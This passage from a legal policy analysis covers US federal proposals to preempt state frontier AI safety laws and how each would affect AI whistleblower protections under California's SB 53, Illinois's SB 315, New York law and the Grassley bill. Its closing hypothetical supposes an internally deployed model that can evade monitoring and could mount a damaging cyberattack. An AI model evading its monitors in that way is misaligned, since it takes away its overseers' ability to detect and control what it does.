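Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 made it harder to dismiss frontier safety laws as a response to speculative risks. Until then, Bullock writes, the White House had spent months playing down national security risks from AI and had addressed the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. By June, the White House had set up voluntary reviews of frontier models and restricted Fable 5.

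The effect was clearest in Congress. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, but in June he offered federal safety duties in return for preemption. Trahan wrote that the news about Mythos had motivated her to join him. Opponents of frontier laws still targeted them, but increasingly proposed to replace them rather than only remove them.

Neither the Justice Department nor the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) changed course in the same way. The department joined the Colorado lawsuit after the Mythos announcement, and in July the FTC again cited Colorado's law as its example of state interference with AI models' answers.

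Colorado's repeal of its 2024 act also helped shift attention to frontier laws by removing the example that critics had used most. The repeal came a few weeks after the Mythos announcement and a few weeks before the June draft, so its effect is difficult to separate from that of the announcement. Other states still had discrimination rules. Illinois, for instance, has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

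### What broad and narrow clauses do to each kind of law

A broad preemption clause removes both kinds of law at once, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) warned that the 2025 moratorium would. The later proposals treat the two kinds differently:

| Proposal | Frontier safety laws | A law like Colorado's SB 189 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Unenforceable | Unenforceable |
| June 2026 draft | Largely preempted | Developer's documentation duty at risk; the employer's duties to applicants probably survive |
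| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Probably preempted where they require more than federal law | Survives |
| FRONTIER Act with the November revisions | Stronger state standards survive | Survives |

Under the July text, the Denver hospital would still have to notify job applicants and reconsider their cases, because SB 189 is not about catastrophic risk. The bill would do nothing for the hospital or for conservatives who want Washington to stop states from regulating bias in AI.

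The groups behind the January letter therefore have less reason to support a narrow clause, and some may dislike the provisions attached to it. NetChoice, which signed the letter, had objected to the audits in the June draft, even though that draft would have preempted more state laws than the July bill. Such objections suggest that a bill limited to frontier laws would need votes from elsewhere, though they don't show that supporters have abandoned preemption.

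Preemption limited to frontier laws might win some support from people who opposed broader versions. After the June draft appeared, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objected that it contained no protections against discrimination by AI, and called "leaving civil rights behind" unacceptable, in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Leaving state discrimination laws in place would partly answer her complaint, though it would create no new federal protection. Bullock expected child safety advocates to drop their opposition too if the sponsors clearly limited preemption to frontier laws.

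## What would happen to whistleblower protections

State regulators learn about catastrophic risks mostly from developers' reports. If a report leaves something out, an employee may be the only person who can tell regulators. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 therefore bar frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report dangers. None of the main preemption clauses mentions these protections, so whether they survive would depend on how courts classified them.

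### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but a practice in frontier AI can be dangerous without being illegal. SB 53, for example, does not prohibit a developer from releasing a model it has found dangerous, so an employee who reported such a release might not be reporting a violation.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had given Kokotajlo little protection.

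The size of the gap depends on the state. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. Since 2022, New York's equivalent, section 740 of its Labor Law, has also covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, even if the conduct that creates them is legal. Illinois's Whistleblower Act covers such reports too. The gap is therefore widest in California, where Bullock notes that most of the relevant employees live.

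### What SB 53 protects

California's *SB 53* partly closes the gap by adding a chapter to the Labor Code that protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This would cover someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but might not cover an engineer who maintains data centers and happens to see an alarming test result. The definition does not mention contractors.

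The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's safety rules or that a catastrophic risk from its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The danger must be very large, so a report that a model could help thieves steal $10 million would not qualify.

The chapter covers more models than SB 53's other duties do. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers any general-purpose model a frontier developer builds, even one below the computing threshold. An employee could therefore report a danger from a smaller model that the company's safety framework does not have to cover.

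The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists, state legislators, and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives developers' incident reports. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of employees' reports.

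Frontier developers may not retaliate against a covered employee for making a protected report, or use a contract, such as a nondisclosure agreement, to prevent one. Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. They must update the employee who made the report each month on the investigation, and share reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, except anyone accused in the report.

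An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The main difficulty is proving why the company acted. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for an unrelated reason, which she disputes.

SB 53 makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. An employee need only show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. It can also make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. The act's $1 million civil penalties do not cover retaliation,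 so enforcement depends largely on employees' willingness to sue.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois will apply nearly the same rules to frontier developers from 1 January 2027, according to the Illinois General Assembly's enacted text of SB 315. Covered employees will also be able to report to the state emergency management agency. But SB 315 omits California's rules on proof, temporary relief and legal fees. It creates no private right to sue, and its civil penalties do not cover retaliation.

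Illinois's general Whistleblower Act makes up for much of this, because employees can sue under it. SB 315 amends that act to protect anyone who in good faith reports a violation of the new AI law. An engineer in Illinois worried about a legal but dangerous practice could rely on the general act without being a "covered employee" or showing that the danger was catastrophic.

SB 315 also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employee reports made under section 30 from the public records law, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. Read literally, the exemption does not cover the reports it was evidently meant to keep confidential.

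New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. A summary in the National Law Review lists a ban on retaliation, but it seems to describe an earlier version of the bill. The omission matters less than it appears to because section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who tell a public body about a serious danger. They must usually try to notify the employer first, but not if the danger is imminent and serious. But New York does not require developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

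### What the federal bills offer

Section 113 of Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would ban retaliation against whistleblowers. It would cover far more people than SB 53, since it applies to current and former employees and contractors of almost any business. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or a supervisor. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay.

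The draft would protect workers who report an "AI violation", which it defines as a violation of federal law related to developing, deploying or operating AI. Bullock calls this definition a serious defect because it leaves out dangers that break no law. He adds that state laws, including California's, already protect reports of violations, so the federal protection would add little.

That is mostly right for a California employee, but less so elsewhere. Texas's whistleblower statute, for instance, covers only public employees. Section 113 would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. States generally can't do this themselves because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides their bans.

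Section 113 of the draft might also protect whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law. It covers "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the federal civil service law, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A fired engineer could argue that Congress meant to apply that standard to the private sector. The company would reply that those paragraphs protect only federal employees and applicants for federal jobs. The engineer's reading would give the phrase more effect, but it is an indirect way to create such an important right, and a court might reject it.

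The July FRONTIER Act dropped the ban on retaliation. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, and an employee could presumably do the same. But this channel covers only incidents that have already happened, not warnings about possible ones. The department would have to review developers' reports but could ignore the public's, and the bill would not stop a company from firing an employee for using the channel.

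It is unclear whether Trahan's November revisions would add a ban on retaliation. It is also unclear whether the SAFE AI Act would include one, because Rep. Sara Jacobs's office has released only an outline of the bill.

### Grassley's bill

One federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, does address dangers that break no law. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five senators from both parties. Much of section 113 repeats its wording, including its remedies, but Grassley's definition of an AI violation also covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

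The bill separately protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal the most advanced AI technology. An employee who reported that a company was storing model weights carelessly would be protected even if no one had stolen them yet.

Bullock calls the bill the "gold standard" for federal AI whistleblower legislation. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, finds that the bill already performs well against best practice, though the group would like Congress to strengthen it. The bill protects reports to government and within the company, but not to the press. It also allows only 90 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, because it borrows the procedure for airline whistleblowers, even though its own deadlines for going to court run to several years.

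The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* shows the bill still in committee in June 2026, and no later action is known. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

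When Grassley introduced the bill, MeriTalk reported that Obernolte would lead the House version with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. But Obernolte then put a narrower protection in his June draft and none in his July bill. Given his reported role in the earlier bill, he probably didn't do this because he opposed the idea. According to Bullock, Trahan's office had signaled that it might fix the whistleblower section in a later draft.

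### Whether state protections would survive preemption

General whistleblower laws would survive nearly any of the proposals, because they apply to every employer and both the June draft and the July bill preserve generally applicable laws. Employees in New York and Illinois would therefore still be protected when reporting dangers that break no law, even if Congress preempted every frontier safety law.

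Those exceptions don't cover SB 53's whistleblower chapter, because the chapter applies only to frontier developers. It would survive preemption only if it falls outside the preemption clauses.

Courts have been reluctant to treat whistleblower claims as safety regulation. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), a technician at a nuclear fuel plant sued under state law after reporting safety violations and losing her job. Although federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety and has its own protections for nuclear whistleblowers, the Supreme Court unanimously let her claim proceed because its effect on safety decisions was too indirect to trigger preemption. In *Watson v. Air Methods* (2017), a federal appeals court allowed a flight paramedic's state whistleblower claim despite a federal clause preempting state laws "related to" airline services. Both workers relied on general state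 law, so the cases help California but don't settle whether its whistleblower protections would survive preemption.

#### The 2025 moratorium and Baumgartner's bill

These proposals would bar enforcement of state laws "regulating" AI models or systems. California could argue that its whistleblower chapter regulates how a company treats its staff. A developer would answer that the chapter applies only to AI companies and exists to control AI risks. The outcome is uncertain, but the chapter would have a better chance of surviving preemption than SB 53's framework requirement, which directly affects how a company handles its models.

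#### The June draft

A ban on retaliation probably does not count as "specifically regulating the development" of a model, because it concerns employment and a company can obey it without changing how it trains or tests anything. The sponsors may have intended otherwise. Roll Call quotes a document from Trahan's office that mentions whistleblower protection alongside transparency and auditing in explaining the plan to "federalize" state frontier laws. But that document would not bind a court, and the draft does not make section 113 the only remedy for whistleblowers.

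#### The July bill

The FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It defines transparency and incident reporting as disclosure and reporting "by a developer". An employee who goes to the attorney general is not the developer and often acts against its wishes. The ban on retaliation should therefore survive, although a company could argue that a rule against silencing employees is a rule about disclosure.

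The anonymous internal process is more vulnerable to preemption. The bill's definition of transparency includes a developer's disclosures to any "other person" about how it manages catastrophic risks. SB 53 requires a company to give an employee who reports a danger monthly updates on what it has done about it, which closely fits that definition. If the clause applies to existing laws, a court could strike down the update requirement and leave the ban on retaliation in place.

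The whole chapter should survive under a federal floor like the one Trahan proposed in November, because the July bill contains no federal protection that could be stronger than the chapter's.

Preemption could also weaken the chapter indirectly. Half of it protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53, and a company can't violate duties that no longer bind it. Federal duties would eventually replace many of them, and California's general law protects reports of federal violations too. But under both of Obernolte and Trahan's bills, preemption would begin up to a year before developers had to publish and follow a federal framework. An employee who found during that gap that a company was ignoring its safety framework might have no violation to report and would then have to show a catastrophic danger, which is much harder.

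### A California engineer's report

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests models for dangerous behavior at a large frontier developer. The company begins using an unreleased model to run its research and gives the model access to most of the company's computers. The engineer's tests suggest that the model can evade monitoring and could carry out a cyberattack causing billions of dollars in damage. Managers review the results, follow the company's framework and continue using the model, without breaking any law. The engineer tells California's attorney general about the results, and the company fires the engineer.

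SB 53 probably protects the engineer today. Assessing these risks is part of the engineer's job, the attorney general is a permitted recipient of such reports, and the feared damage exceeds $1 billion. The company could still argue that the tests did not give the engineer reasonable cause to believe in a "specific and substantial" danger. No court is known to have interpreted that phrase in SB 53. California's general whistleblower law would not help, because the engineer reported no violation.

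The table shows how each federal proposal would change this, on the assumption that the engineer's belief was reasonable.

| Federal law | SB 53's protection | Federal protection |
|---|---|---|
| None, as on 5 December 2026 | Yes | None specific to AI |
| 2025 moratorium or Baumgartner's bill | Uncertain | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | Probably survives | Doubtful, because the company broke no federal law |
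| FRONTIER Act, July text | Probably survives | None |
| FRONTIER Act with the November revisions | Should survive | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Should survive if the bill is a floor | Unclear until the sponsors publish a text |
| Grassley's bill, alone or with any of these | Same as without it | Probably yes |

Grassley's bill has no clause on state law, so the engineer could use it together with SB 53 if SB 53 survived. If another federal law preempted SB 53's protection, Grassley's bill would become the engineer's main defense.

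Even then, the bill might not protect the engineer. The engineer would have to reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond appropriately to the danger, and managers who reviewed the results would say that they had responded. The engineer's report to a state attorney general's office does seem to qualify, because the bill protects reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without specifying a federal one, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects corporate whistleblowers, specifies "Federal".

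The bill also protects only "lawful" acts, and the company could claim that the engineer had illegally disclosed trade secrets. Federal trade secret law gives immunity for confidential reports to officials about suspected violations of law, but the engineer did not suspect a violation. The bill would prevent the company from relying on a nondisclosure agreement, but it would leave some doubt about the trade secret claim. Congress could remove that doubt by extending the immunity to reports of serious dangers.
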